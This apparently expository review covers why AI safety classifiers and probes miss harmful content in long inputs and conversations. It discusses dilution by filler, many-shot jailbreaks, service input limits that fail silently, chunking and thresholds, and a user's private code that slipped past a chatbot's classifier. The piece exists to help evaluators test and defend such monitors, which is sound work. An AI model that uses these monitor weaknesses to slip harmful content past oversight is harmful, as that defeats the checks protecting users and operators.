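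The split is only approximate because repeated text is unusual input. When the same request appears 500 times, a guard has 500 chances to detect it, which could hide some of the drop in detection caused by length. But few guards will have been trained on such text, so its unfamiliarity could also cause misses.

Another of the team's tests suggests that length can reduce detection more than the repetition control implies. It uses 320 many-shot jailbreaks, long attack prompts in which harmful examples come before the request. Because the examples are harmful, dilution by harmless text shouldn't explain misses here. Yet the average recall of six guards fell from 93.3% on the shortest prompts, at around 4,000 words, to 39.4% on the longest, at up to 58,000. Unparseable outputs account for some of this. They made up 88.1% of YuFeng-XGuard's outputs, and it caught only 10.6% of the attacks overall.

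Studies of other tasks disagree about whether length alone hurts performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank spaces as filler or masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it.

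*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes the masking result. Masked filler leaves a long gap in the token numbering, and models don't encounter such gaps in training. Liu had small models look up a "secret code" in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, one model's accuracy stayed between 96% and 99%, but masking the same filler cut it to about 50%. Filling the space with other secret codes, some of them contradicting the right one, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and above.

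Two differences between the tasks may explain why neutral filler hurts performance so little in Liu's test while Wikipedia text hurts guard models so much. Liu's question names the item to look up, whereas nothing in a guard's input points to the unsafe passage. The guard also has to judge the whole text, and harmless text is some evidence that the whole is harmless. Liu accepts that length may still hurt tasks that need reasoning, and found that blank padding lowered one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. An evaluator can't tell from other people's experiments how length affects a particular guard, but can run both the filler and repetition tests on it.

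### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues also examined attention in six of the guards to see why filler lowers recall. At each token, the model gives every token so far a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. These weights add up to 1. The team measured them at the last token of the input, where the guard produces its verdict.

As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the guards' attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and their attention on the filler rose. If attention had been proportional to length, it would have fallen by a factor of 128, because the passage stayed the same length. The guards still gave the unsafe passage more attention than its share of the input, but not enough to offset the added filler.

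The next step is the output score. Before answering, the guard gives each possible verdict a number called a logit, and the team defined

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

so that the guard answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. With filler, the average margin shrank in all six guards, and for several of them many unsafe items crossed below zero. With repetition, the attention on the passage rose and the margins showed no systematic decline.

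Attention and margins could both fall simply because they depend on length. The team therefore calculated the correlations between the measures after removing the effect of length, using one average for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. These 48 averages come from only six models, so they are not independent, and a guard that is better in general could score higher on all three measures. Liu's trials give firmer support for the link with attention. Across 126,473 trials on five models, attention on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in model performance, while length explained 2% to 8%.

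Interventions are better evidence of cause. In one, Chen and colleagues hid everything except the unsafe passage and the guard's instructions. At lengths of 8,192 words and above, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. For comparison, they left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the passage, and the guards flagged 24.0% of inputs. The team concludes that recall recovered because the unsafe text was visible, rather than because the input was shorter. The comparison can't show that, because guards should classify an input without the unsafe passage as safe. A better control would keep the passage visible and add the filler back in steps.

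All of the flags in the 24.0% are false alarms on filler that several guards had already cleared. Some of the 47.8% in the full condition may also have nothing to do with the unsafe passage. If so, recall on long inputs overstates how often guards detect the harm. An evaluator can check this by running the guards on the filler alone and comparing the two rates.

The second, narrower intervention changed only some of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. The team picked out the 5% of heads that most consistently gave more attention to the unsafe passage than to the filler. Multiplying those heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention to the passage therefore affects the verdict, but these heads account for only a small part of the lost recall.

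If filler only shrinks the margin, a lower threshold for long inputs might catch some of the missed attacks. Evaluators should save the scores as well as the verdicts to test this at a fixed false positive rate. A lower threshold won't always work. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt-injection detectors on new kinds of attack and found that they gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks. A threshold low enough to catch those would also flag many harmless inputs.

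### What the loss does to overall recall

Suppose an operator uses Llama Guard 3 and receives unsafe inputs of five lengths, half of them short. Write $u_k$ for the share of unsafe inputs at length $k$ and $r_k$ for recall at that length. Overall recall is

$$r = \sum_k u_k r_k$$

For 1,000 unsafe inputs, using the measured recall and an invented mix of lengths:

| Words | Unsafe inputs | Recall | Caught | Missed |
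|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 500 | 66.1% | 331 | 169 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 37.7% | 75 | 125 |
| 4,096 | 150 | 25.9% | 39 | 111 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 15.7% | 16 | 84 |
| 32,768 | 50 | 14.5% | 7 | 43 |
| All | 1,000 | 46.8% | 468 | 532 |

A test on 256-word inputs would have given a detection rate of 66%, but the true rate for this mix is about 47%. The gap varies by guard. With the same mix, the rate falls from 84% to 82% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and from 86% to 61% for WildGuard.

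The weights have to reflect the lengths of *unsafe* inputs, which may be longer or shorter than ordinary ones. Operators mostly learn about unsafe inputs from the ones their classifier flags, and that sample is skewed towards lengths where recall is higher. In the example, short inputs make up 71% of the caught inputs but only 50% of all unsafe inputs. An operator who took the weights from the caught inputs would estimate overall recall at 56%. Dividing the number caught at each length by the recall at that length removes the bias, provided the recall figures are right for that operator's inputs.

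If attackers learn that long unsafe inputs get through, they will send more of them, and overall recall will fall even though the classifier hasn't changed. If the five lengths were equally common, Llama Guard 3's recall would be 32%. For deliberate attacks, recall at the worst length is therefore a better guide than average recall.

### Whether inserted passages are too artificial

Few people send a harmful request in the middle of unrelated encyclopedia articles. Guards might do badly on such inputs because the inputs are so unusual, and might do better on real long documents.

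Chen and colleagues tested part of this objection by replacing the Wikipedia text with real chatbot conversations from WildChat, source code, and Chinese Wikipedia articles. Average recall for six guards fell every time:

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 | 32,768 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | 41.3 |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 34.7 |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | 33.0 |

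These tests are small, with about 50 unsafe passages per length for each kind of filler, so the differences between the three rows are uncertain. But the fall in detection is too large and consistent to be due to chance, and it shows that the problem isn't limited to English Wikipedia. The researchers still inserted a complete passage into unrelated text each time, so the tests don't cover harmful content that belongs to the document.

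Two other tests come closer to measuring the effect of length. In one of the team's attack sets, a language model wrote the harmless text around each harmful request. The 960 prompts average about 4,600 words, and the six guards caught between 35% and 93% of them. Recall was lower on longer prompts. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on inputs as long as real documents and reports that most either flagged nearly everything or missed the injections entirely. It concludes that results from short benchmarks don't carry over to long inputs.

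Real documents could be easier or harder to classify than SafetyNIAH inputs. A manual for making a weapon may discuss the weapon on every page, so there is little dilution. Someone trying to evade the classifier may write surrounding text that makes a harmful request seem to belong there. Chen and colleagues say the next step is to collect naturally occurring long inputs. Until evaluators have enough of them, the SafetyNIAH curve is most useful for comparing guards and finding the length at which each starts to fail. The exact percentages may not hold for any particular service.

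### Independent tests

Two groups unconnected to *LongGuard* had published similar experiments ten months earlier. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The models estimated fairly well how many sentences were harmful, even while they picked the wrong ones.

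This supports the dilution result with different models, data and filler, but the sizes of the drops in the two studies can't be compared. Ghorbanpour and Fraser measure recall by sentence, so a model that finds three of ten harmful sentences scores 30%, whereas a safety classifier that found the same three would have flagged the input correctly. Their models generally did best on harmful sentences near the beginning and worst on those near the end, whereas the guards in SafetyNIAH did worst in the middle. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also note that the sentences in their random lists don't follow from one another, which may make the task easier than reading a real document.

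The other study, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), combined 6,795 harmful queries with harmless Wikipedia passages, as a system does when it looks up documents before answering. With five passages added, the five guards changed their verdict on 10.9% of queries on average, and 72% of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. One passage caused most of the changes, and adding up to ten caused few more, so the paper infers that length is probably not the main cause.

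Their own breakdown weakens that inference. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts went from right to wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled out, but with ten passages, 95% did. The number of changed verdicts levelled off, but a growing share of them were missed harms. The inputs were also fairly short compared with SafetyNIAH's, since each passage is about a paragraph or more of text. Most of the damage Chen and colleagues measured came from longer inputs than these.

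The errors shifted in the same direction in both studies. When She and colleagues added passages to safe queries, most of the changed verdicts were corrections of false alarms. Harmless text moved the guards towards "safe" whether or not the query was safe. Similarly, 11 of the 15 configurations in SafetyNIAH flagged fewer safe items as the filler grew. An operator who watches only the false alarm rate could mistake this for an improvement.

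### Tests of what the model generates

The *LongSafety* benchmark (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests language models' answers rather than a classifier. It has 1,543 cases, each with an instruction and related web documents averaging 5,424 words. Lu, Cheng and colleagues gave the cases to 16 models and had a panel of prompted language models judge whether each answer was safe. The panel agreed with the correct labels 92% of the time on a test set.

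| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. When the input included documents, Lu and colleagues tested the instruction both before and after the documents, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without documents, one safe answer was enough. If Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 74.2% of the time and its two answers were independent, the stricter rule alone would lower its score to 55%. Its score with documents was 13.4%, so most of the fall would still be unexplained.

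None of these percentages can substitute for a classifier's recall, because a model can avoid a harmful answer by refusing, while a classifier has to flag unsafe text however the model would respond. But if long documents make the model more likely to give a harmful answer and the classifier more likely to miss unsafe text, the classifier is weakest on the inputs where the operator most needs it. An evaluator can measure how often both fail by running them on the same long inputs.

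## How a classifier combines evidence across a long input

A classifier has to reduce a long input to one verdict. A guard model does this through attention, and its developers don't directly set the rule for combining evidence. An activation probe scores every token and needs an explicit rule for combining the scores. A service that splits long texts likewise needs a rule for combining the verdicts on the pieces. Some rules lead to missed harm in long inputs and others to false alarms, so an evaluator who knows the rule can tell which error to look for.

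### Cutting off the input

Some classifiers read only the first $m$ tokens of an input:

$$\text{score}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1, \dots, x_m)$$

Classifiers that read only the first $m$ tokens can't detect anything after that point, however well they do on short inputs. A test can fail to show this if the harm runs through the whole text. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, one half of the guard reads only the first 256 tokens and the other half processes the whole prompt. On moderation prompts of over 1,000 tokens, the half that truncates had the higher average AUC, 0.79 against 0.55. Pieces from the start, middle and end of these prompts were about equally easy to classify, so that half lost little by reading only the start. To reveal the problem, a test set needs items whose unsafe part comes after the cut-off.

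Operators who buy a moderation service should check its input limit and what happens to longer inputs. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters for text analysis, or roughly 1,700 words. It advises customers to split longer texts but doesn't explain how to combine the results. The limit for custom categories is 1,000 characters. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the company's attack detector also accepts up to 10,000 characters and returns an error above that, so the operator at least knows that some text went unchecked.

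Other services may give no such warning. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says that above a filter's limit, detection becomes less accurate "but no error is returned". It gives a limit of 2,000 tokens for the filter that detects prompt injections and jailbreaks, but one version of Google Cloud's quotas page gives 10,000 and another gives 65,536. Even the highest figure is about 7% of the roughly one million tokens that Gemini can process. Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 megabytes. OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, *Moderation*, gives no maximum text length and no advice on splitting long inputs.

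Documented limits can also be wrong. On Microsoft's support forum, J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, described a tool that checks answers against source documents. The tool gave the expected result for 750 characters and the opposite result for 751, but returned an error only above the documented limit of 7,500. This is one user's report, but evaluators can easily run a similar check. They can take an item that the classifier flags, add harmless text, and submit it at several lengths below the documented limit and just above it.

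### Averages, attention and maximums

Suppose a probe gives token $j$ a score $s_j$, and positive scores indicate harm. The simplest rule is to average the scores of all $n$ tokens. If twenty tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, the average in a text of 100 tokens is +0.2, so the probe flags it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.88, so the probe passes it as safe. With these scores, the average falls below zero once the text is longer than 120 tokens.

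An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It learns a second score $q_j$ for how relevant each token is, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_i}}$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, so this is still an average and harmless text can dilute it. Suppose $q_j$ is 5 points higher for the twenty harmful tokens than for the others, which gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a 1,000-token input, the harmful tokens get 75% of the total weight, but in a 900,000-token input they get 0.3%. To get half the weight at that length, their $q_j$ would have to be 10.7 points higher than the others'.

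Taking the maximum avoids dilution altogether:

$$\text{score} = \max_{j} s_j$$

The drawback is that a single misread token is enough to trigger a flag. Two compromises take the maximum over local averages instead. A moving-average probe updates a running score at each token,

$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}$$

and reports its highest value. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, following earlier work at Anthropic. A rolling-window probe averages the scores within each run of $w$ neighbouring tokens and reports the highest average. The Google DeepMind version uses windows of ten tokens and attention weights within each window:

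$$\text{score} = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_j}}$$

These are the scores in the example above when the twenty harmful tokens are consecutive. The last column is for a safe text with one stray token at +5. For simplicity, the rolling window weights its tokens equally.

| Rule | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 900,000 | 1 stray token in 1,000 |
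|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | +3.5 | −0.98 | −0.2 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Moving average | +5 | +5 | +2 |
| Rolling window of ten | +5 | +5 | −0.4 |

Only the rolling window gets all three right. However, two stray tokens in the same window would raise its average to +0.2, and a long text has many windows in which that could happen. If each of $N$ independent windows has a probability $f$ of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

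$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If one flagged window is enough to flag a whole input, a probe that wrongly flags one window in 100,000 would flag 63% of safe inputs that contain 100,000 independent windows. Real windows overlap and come from the same document, so their errors tend to occur together and the true figure would be lower. Even so, the false positive rate on short inputs is a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

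Tests on moderately long texts can make taking the maximum score look better than it is. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares rules for detecting made-up facts in long answers, and the maximum has the highest mean AUC in all six conditions. On one model, its lead over averaging grows from 8.1 points to 12.1 when the length limit rises from 256 tokens to 1,024. The prompts and the mix of labels also changed, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even the longest answers have far fewer chances for a false alarm than a million-token prompt. AUC is also computed here on answers of similar length, so it doesn't measure whether one threshold works for both short and long inputs.

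### How the Google DeepMind team tested its probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training mixture had 3,175 examples, of which 41 were conversations and none were long prompts. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on separate validation prompts, which were all short. It also used those prompts to set the thresholds. The tests on long prompts therefore measure how well a probe trained and tuned entirely on short text works on long text.

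There were nine test sets. Four were safe:

- ordinary coding prompts
- legitimate cybersecurity questions
- conversations about security that never turn malicious
- long prompts made from ordinary coding requests

The other five contained attacks:

- short attacks of under 10,000 tokens
- conversations that begin innocently and become malicious
- long attacks
- short attacks modified with known jailbreaks
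- short attacks rewritten as narratives

The team made the long safe prompts by having Gemini recall software repositories related to a coding request, then putting the request before or after the code. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The long attacks had the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team discarded 1,711 of 2,147 candidate attacks because their requests also appeared in the training data. Judging by the reported percentages, about 231 of the remaining attacks were in the test set. The team made the long prompts close to the maximum length, so the results don't show, as a SafetyNIAH curve would, the length at which each probe starts to fail.

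The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the validation sets:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These are the results, in percent, for nine of the probes and the three prompted language models:

| Classifier | Short safe flagged | Long safe flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Safe conversations flagged | Malicious conversations missed |
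|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 63.3 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.3 | 35.9 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 29.3 |
| Moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 5.4 |
| Maximum | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 30.5 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.1 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 20.9 |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 70.5 | 2.7 |
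| Rolling window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 26.3 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 14.8 | 27.4 |

The attention probe does about as well as the rest on short attacks, missing 10.0%, but it misses 87.9% of long attacks. The paper says in one passage that attention weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs. Its results suggest otherwise, since the attention probe flagged none of the long safe prompts.

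The maximum-based probes make the opposite error. They find nearly every long attack, but the 20-head version also flags 82.1% of long safe prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones. (Each head is a set of learned weights, and the probe adds up the maximum from each head.) Tests on short inputs would not have revealed either problem. They might even have favoured the attention probe, which had the highest median score, narrowly ahead of AlphaEvolve, when the team tried the designs on open datasets with similar training and test examples.

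The rolling-window probe does well on both kinds of long prompt, and the team selected it for further experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, produced a design that performed about as well overall. It tried about 2,500 probes and arrived at maximum-based rules without being told about them. Its search used some long prompts to score candidates, so its result is weaker evidence of how probes generalize from short text. When the team resampled its training runs, the rolling-window probe beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time, but it beat the plain average and the moving average every time.

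Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out. The rolling window gets similar results when trained only on short prompts.

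No rule worked well on conversations. The two probes that missed the fewest malicious conversations flagged over 70% of the safe ones. Every classifier that flagged fewer than one in eight safe conversations missed at least a fifth of the malicious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a better balance than most but still flagged about one in five safe conversations. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 61 safe conversations, so each one changes the share flagged by 1.6 points. The probes were also trained on only 41 conversations, and more training data might help here as it did for long prompts.

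The paper also ranks the classifiers by overall test error, but the figures don't match its stated weights. They can be reproduced only by giving missed attacks a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from second place to below two of the probes. The separate error rates are a more reliable basis for comparison, and operators can apply their own weights to them.

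### What a cascade adds

Dilution limits how much a cascade can help, because the language model receives only the inputs whose probe scores are uncertain. In the example with twenty harmful tokens, the average falls from +0.2 to −0.88 and then towards −1 as the input gets longer. At scores that low, a cascade would accept the probe's "safe" classification without running the language model. A rolling window keeps the score high, so the cascade can flag the input or send it to the language model.

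Kramár and colleagues compared a range that extends equally on either side of the probe's threshold with one whose lower and upper limits are set separately. Setting the limits separately corrects more errors for the same number of calls to the language model. The resulting cascade had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of inputs sent on at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The team drew its cost curve by trying different limits on the test data, so the best point is probably somewhat optimistic. The team considers this harmless because it varied only one parameter.

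These overall figures don't show what share of long inputs the cascade sends on to its next stage. An evaluator should report that share for each input length, separately for safe and unsafe inputs.

### Splitting the input into chunks

An operator who can't change the classifier can split the text into chunks, run the classifier on each, and treat the whole input as unsafe if any chunk gets a flag. For chunks $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and a classifier that returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the rule is

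$$\text{verdict} = \max_{i} f(c_i)$$

This is the maximum again, with chunks in place of tokens. A false positive rate of 0.1% per chunk becomes about 6.2% over 64 independent chunks. To keep the overall rate at $F$, the operator has to lower the rate per chunk to

$$f = 1-(1-F)^{1/N} \approx \frac{F}{N}$$

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1% over 64 chunks, a classifier can wrongly flag only about 0.0016% of harmless chunks, or one in 64,000. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of chunks and the errors are independent, requiring two flagged chunks instead of one would cut the overall rate from 6.2% to about 0.2%, but the classifier would then miss harm confined to one chunk. The kNNGuard audit tested a compromise between these rules, averaging the scores of the two highest-scoring windows. On long moderation prompts, this gave an AUC of 0.828, against 0.815 for the highest score alone, a difference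 small enough to be chance.

Chunking is common in software that connects applications to moderation services. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield* describes a gateway that packs text into requests of at most 9,500 characters, which leaves some room because the gateway and Azure count characters differently. RageAgainstThePixel's client library for OpenAI's services lets users set the chunk size and overlap, so that a passage cut by one boundary may appear whole in the next chunk. It stops at the first flagged chunk. Ayrshare, which sells a moderation interface, recommends chunks of under 2,000 characters.

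These settings matter a great deal on very long inputs. At four characters per token, a 900,000-token prompt has 3.6 million characters and needs 360 requests of 10,000 characters each. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, and one flagged request flags the whole prompt, about 30% of safe prompts this long would be flagged. With requests of 2,000 characters, each prompt would need 1,800 of them, and about 83% of safe prompts would be flagged.

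Checking more chunks also takes more time and money. Azure rounds each chunk up to the next 1,000 characters for billing, according to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*. The gateway in *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* never truncates text and checks the chunks one after another, with no limit on their number and no overall deadline. At half a second per call, 360 chunks would take three minutes. By default, that gateway blocks the request if a check fails or times out, so a slow check can cause it to refuse a safe input. An evaluation of such a system should count timeouts and errors as well as verdicts.

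Chunking can also miss harm that is visible only when the classifier reads several chunks together.

### Measured gains and costs of chunking

Chen and colleagues tested six guard models on inputs split into chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. The best chunk size depends on the length of the input, so they built a routing table that sets the chunk size, or leaves the input whole, based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. They fitted the table on 70% of the SafetyNIAH passages and tested it on the rest. The guard always classifies the whole input first, and an "unsafe" verdict at that stage is final.

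Their second remedy, attention-head sharpening, changes the guard itself. It applies to the small share of attention heads that focus most on unsafe passages. Each head compares a query $q$ with a key $k_j$ for every token and converts the results into weights. Sharpening divides the results by a number $\tau$ below 1 before that conversion:

$$a_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}k_j}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

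Here $d$ is the length of the key. Dividing by a smaller $\tau$ widens the gaps between the tokens' scores, so the tokens with the most weight get even more. The operator can do this without knowing where the unsafe passage is, but needs access to the model's internals, so the method can't be used on closed services.

The table gives averages for the six guards. Besides SafetyNIAH, the tests include many-shot jailbreaks, harmful requests hidden in generated text, and two sets of long model responses.

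| | Unmodified | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH, F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Many-shot jailbreaks, recall | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Requests in generated text, recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long responses (Qwen3Guard test), F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Long responses (ReasoningShield test), F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| SafetyNIAH, false positive rate | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
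| Text processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Chunking largely removes the effect of length on F1. Average F1 on SafetyNIAH falls from 82.7% at 256 words to 40.2% at 32,768 without chunking, but only from 85.0% to 79.4% with it. Nemotron Guard V2 and V3, the two guards that scored lowest without chunking, each improved by 40 points on average over the five tests, while PolyGuard, which already scored well, didn't improve. Sharpening takes less compute but works less well on the longest inputs, where its best fixed setting reached an F1 of 56.2%.

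F1 makes the trade-off look better than it would be for most operators. About 58% of SafetyNIAH items are unsafe, so a classifier that flags every item has an F1 of 73%. That is higher than the unmodified guards' average and only three points below the score with sharpening. In a service where unsafe inputs are rare, the false positive rate matters far more. Out of 1,000 safe items like those in SafetyNIAH, the unmodified guards would flag 169 and the chunked ones 294.

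The false positive rate also rises steeply with the number of chunks. This table shows it for fixed chunk sizes, without the routing table:

| Words in the input | 64-word chunks | 128-word | 256-word | 512-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

On 32,768-word inputs, the fixed chunk size with the highest F1 was 256 words, and it flagged 45.4% of safe inputs. If each of the 128 chunks independently had a 14.2% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would flag practically every safe input. Many of the false alarms at this size probably come from the inserted passages, which include safe items written to resemble unsafe ones, and each input contains only one inserted passage. Real documents contain more borderline text than the filtered filler, so chunking might cause more false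 alarms on them.

The perfect recall on many-shot jailbreaks should be read with the same caution. That test has no safe inputs, so it can't measure false alarms. Its prompts average 26,000 words, and every fixed chunk size raised false alarms on roughly a third or more of safe SafetyNIAH inputs of about that length. Part of the gain also came from fixing unparseable verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard's recall rose from 10.6% to 100%, but most of its original misses were unparseable. The same fix probably explains why sharpening lowered false alarms on both sets of long responses, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. Sharpening never reverses an "unsafe" verdict, so it could only have removed false alarms that came from unparseable outputs.

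Chen and colleagues don't compare the remedies at the same false positive rate. Lowering the threshold on an unmodified guard would also raise recall and false alarms, without extra computation. An evaluator deciding whether to adopt chunking should adjust the thresholds so that both versions flag the same share of long safe inputs, then compare recall.

### What to test again after a change

Changing the combining rule or the threshold can affect long and short inputs differently. Kramár and colleagues report results for a second set of error weights, in which missed attacks count 1 instead of 5, so the chosen thresholds favour fewer false alarms. AlphaEvolve's miss rate rose from 9.7% to 23.7% on short attacks and from 4.8% to 30.3% on long ones. One maximum-based probe's false alarm rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2% on short prompts but rose from 6.5% to 19.3% on long ones. The weights also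 influenced which training runs the team kept, so the threshold may not account for all of these changes, but whatever the cause, the results on short inputs would have been a misleading guide to those on long inputs.

After such a change, the evaluator should measure recall and the false positive rate again at every length in the coverage table, with the unsafe passage in several positions. If the system splits its input, some passages should fall across a chunk boundary. Short inputs need retesting too, because at 256 words the unmodified guards in *LongGuard* had a higher average F1 than they did with any fixed chunk size. Some test items should also require the classifier to connect distant parts of the text. One task in the kNNGuard audit was to check an answer against an earlier passage. Reading the model's activations at intervals lowered the AUC on this task from 0.607 to 0.562, because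 all the readings except the last came before the answer was complete.

A single threshold may not suit every input length. kNNGuard classifies a prompt by comparing it with stored examples. Replacing short examples with long ones raised the average AUC of its activation-based half from 0.55 to 0.72 on long moderation prompts. Operators can also calibrate a separate threshold for each length band, if they have enough safe inputs in every band, including the long ones, to measure a low false positive rate.

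Changes elsewhere in the system can also make old thresholds wrong. David and Fomin found that the best wording for their classification instruction depended on the combining rule. The instruction improved how the probes ranked inputs but did not recalibrate their scores, so an operator who adds one has to set the threshold again. Operators also have to do this when a vendor replaces the model behind a service. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. An operator who relies on those scores needs a fixed set of short and long test inputs to run after each upgrade.

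## Testing conversations in which risk emerges gradually

A conversation can become unsafe without any message that would be unsafe on its own, whereas an unsafe long document usually contains a passage that a classifier could find. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier was not triggered, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A classifier given only the later messages could not have recognised the risk.

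Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define such cases with two scores. The score $g(t_i)$ uses turn $i$ alone, and $G$ also uses the turns before it. The conversation as a whole is unsafe, and

$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{but} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \ge \theta$$

where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the alarm thresholds for the two scores. The harm may lie in the sum of several acceptable answers, or in a purpose that shifts a little at a time.

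The right label can also change during the conversation. A question may be harmless at turn 2 but unsafe at turn 6, after the user has revealed what the answer is for. Each turn therefore needs its own label, based on everything said up to that point.

### Labelling each turn

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, used 662 simulated conversations averaging 14 turns. Psychologists labelled each user message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others, based on the conversation so far. Three to five psychologists read each conversation independently.

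The annotators agreed more about whether a conversation contained risk than about when it began. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns. When the annotators disagreed about the first risky turn, their choices were about two turns apart on average.

The team counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist did. This cautious rule puts the onset of risk at the earliest turn where anyone saw it, which makes the classifier look slower to detect it. Evaluators should keep the individual labels so they can also measure the delay from the turn where a majority saw risk.

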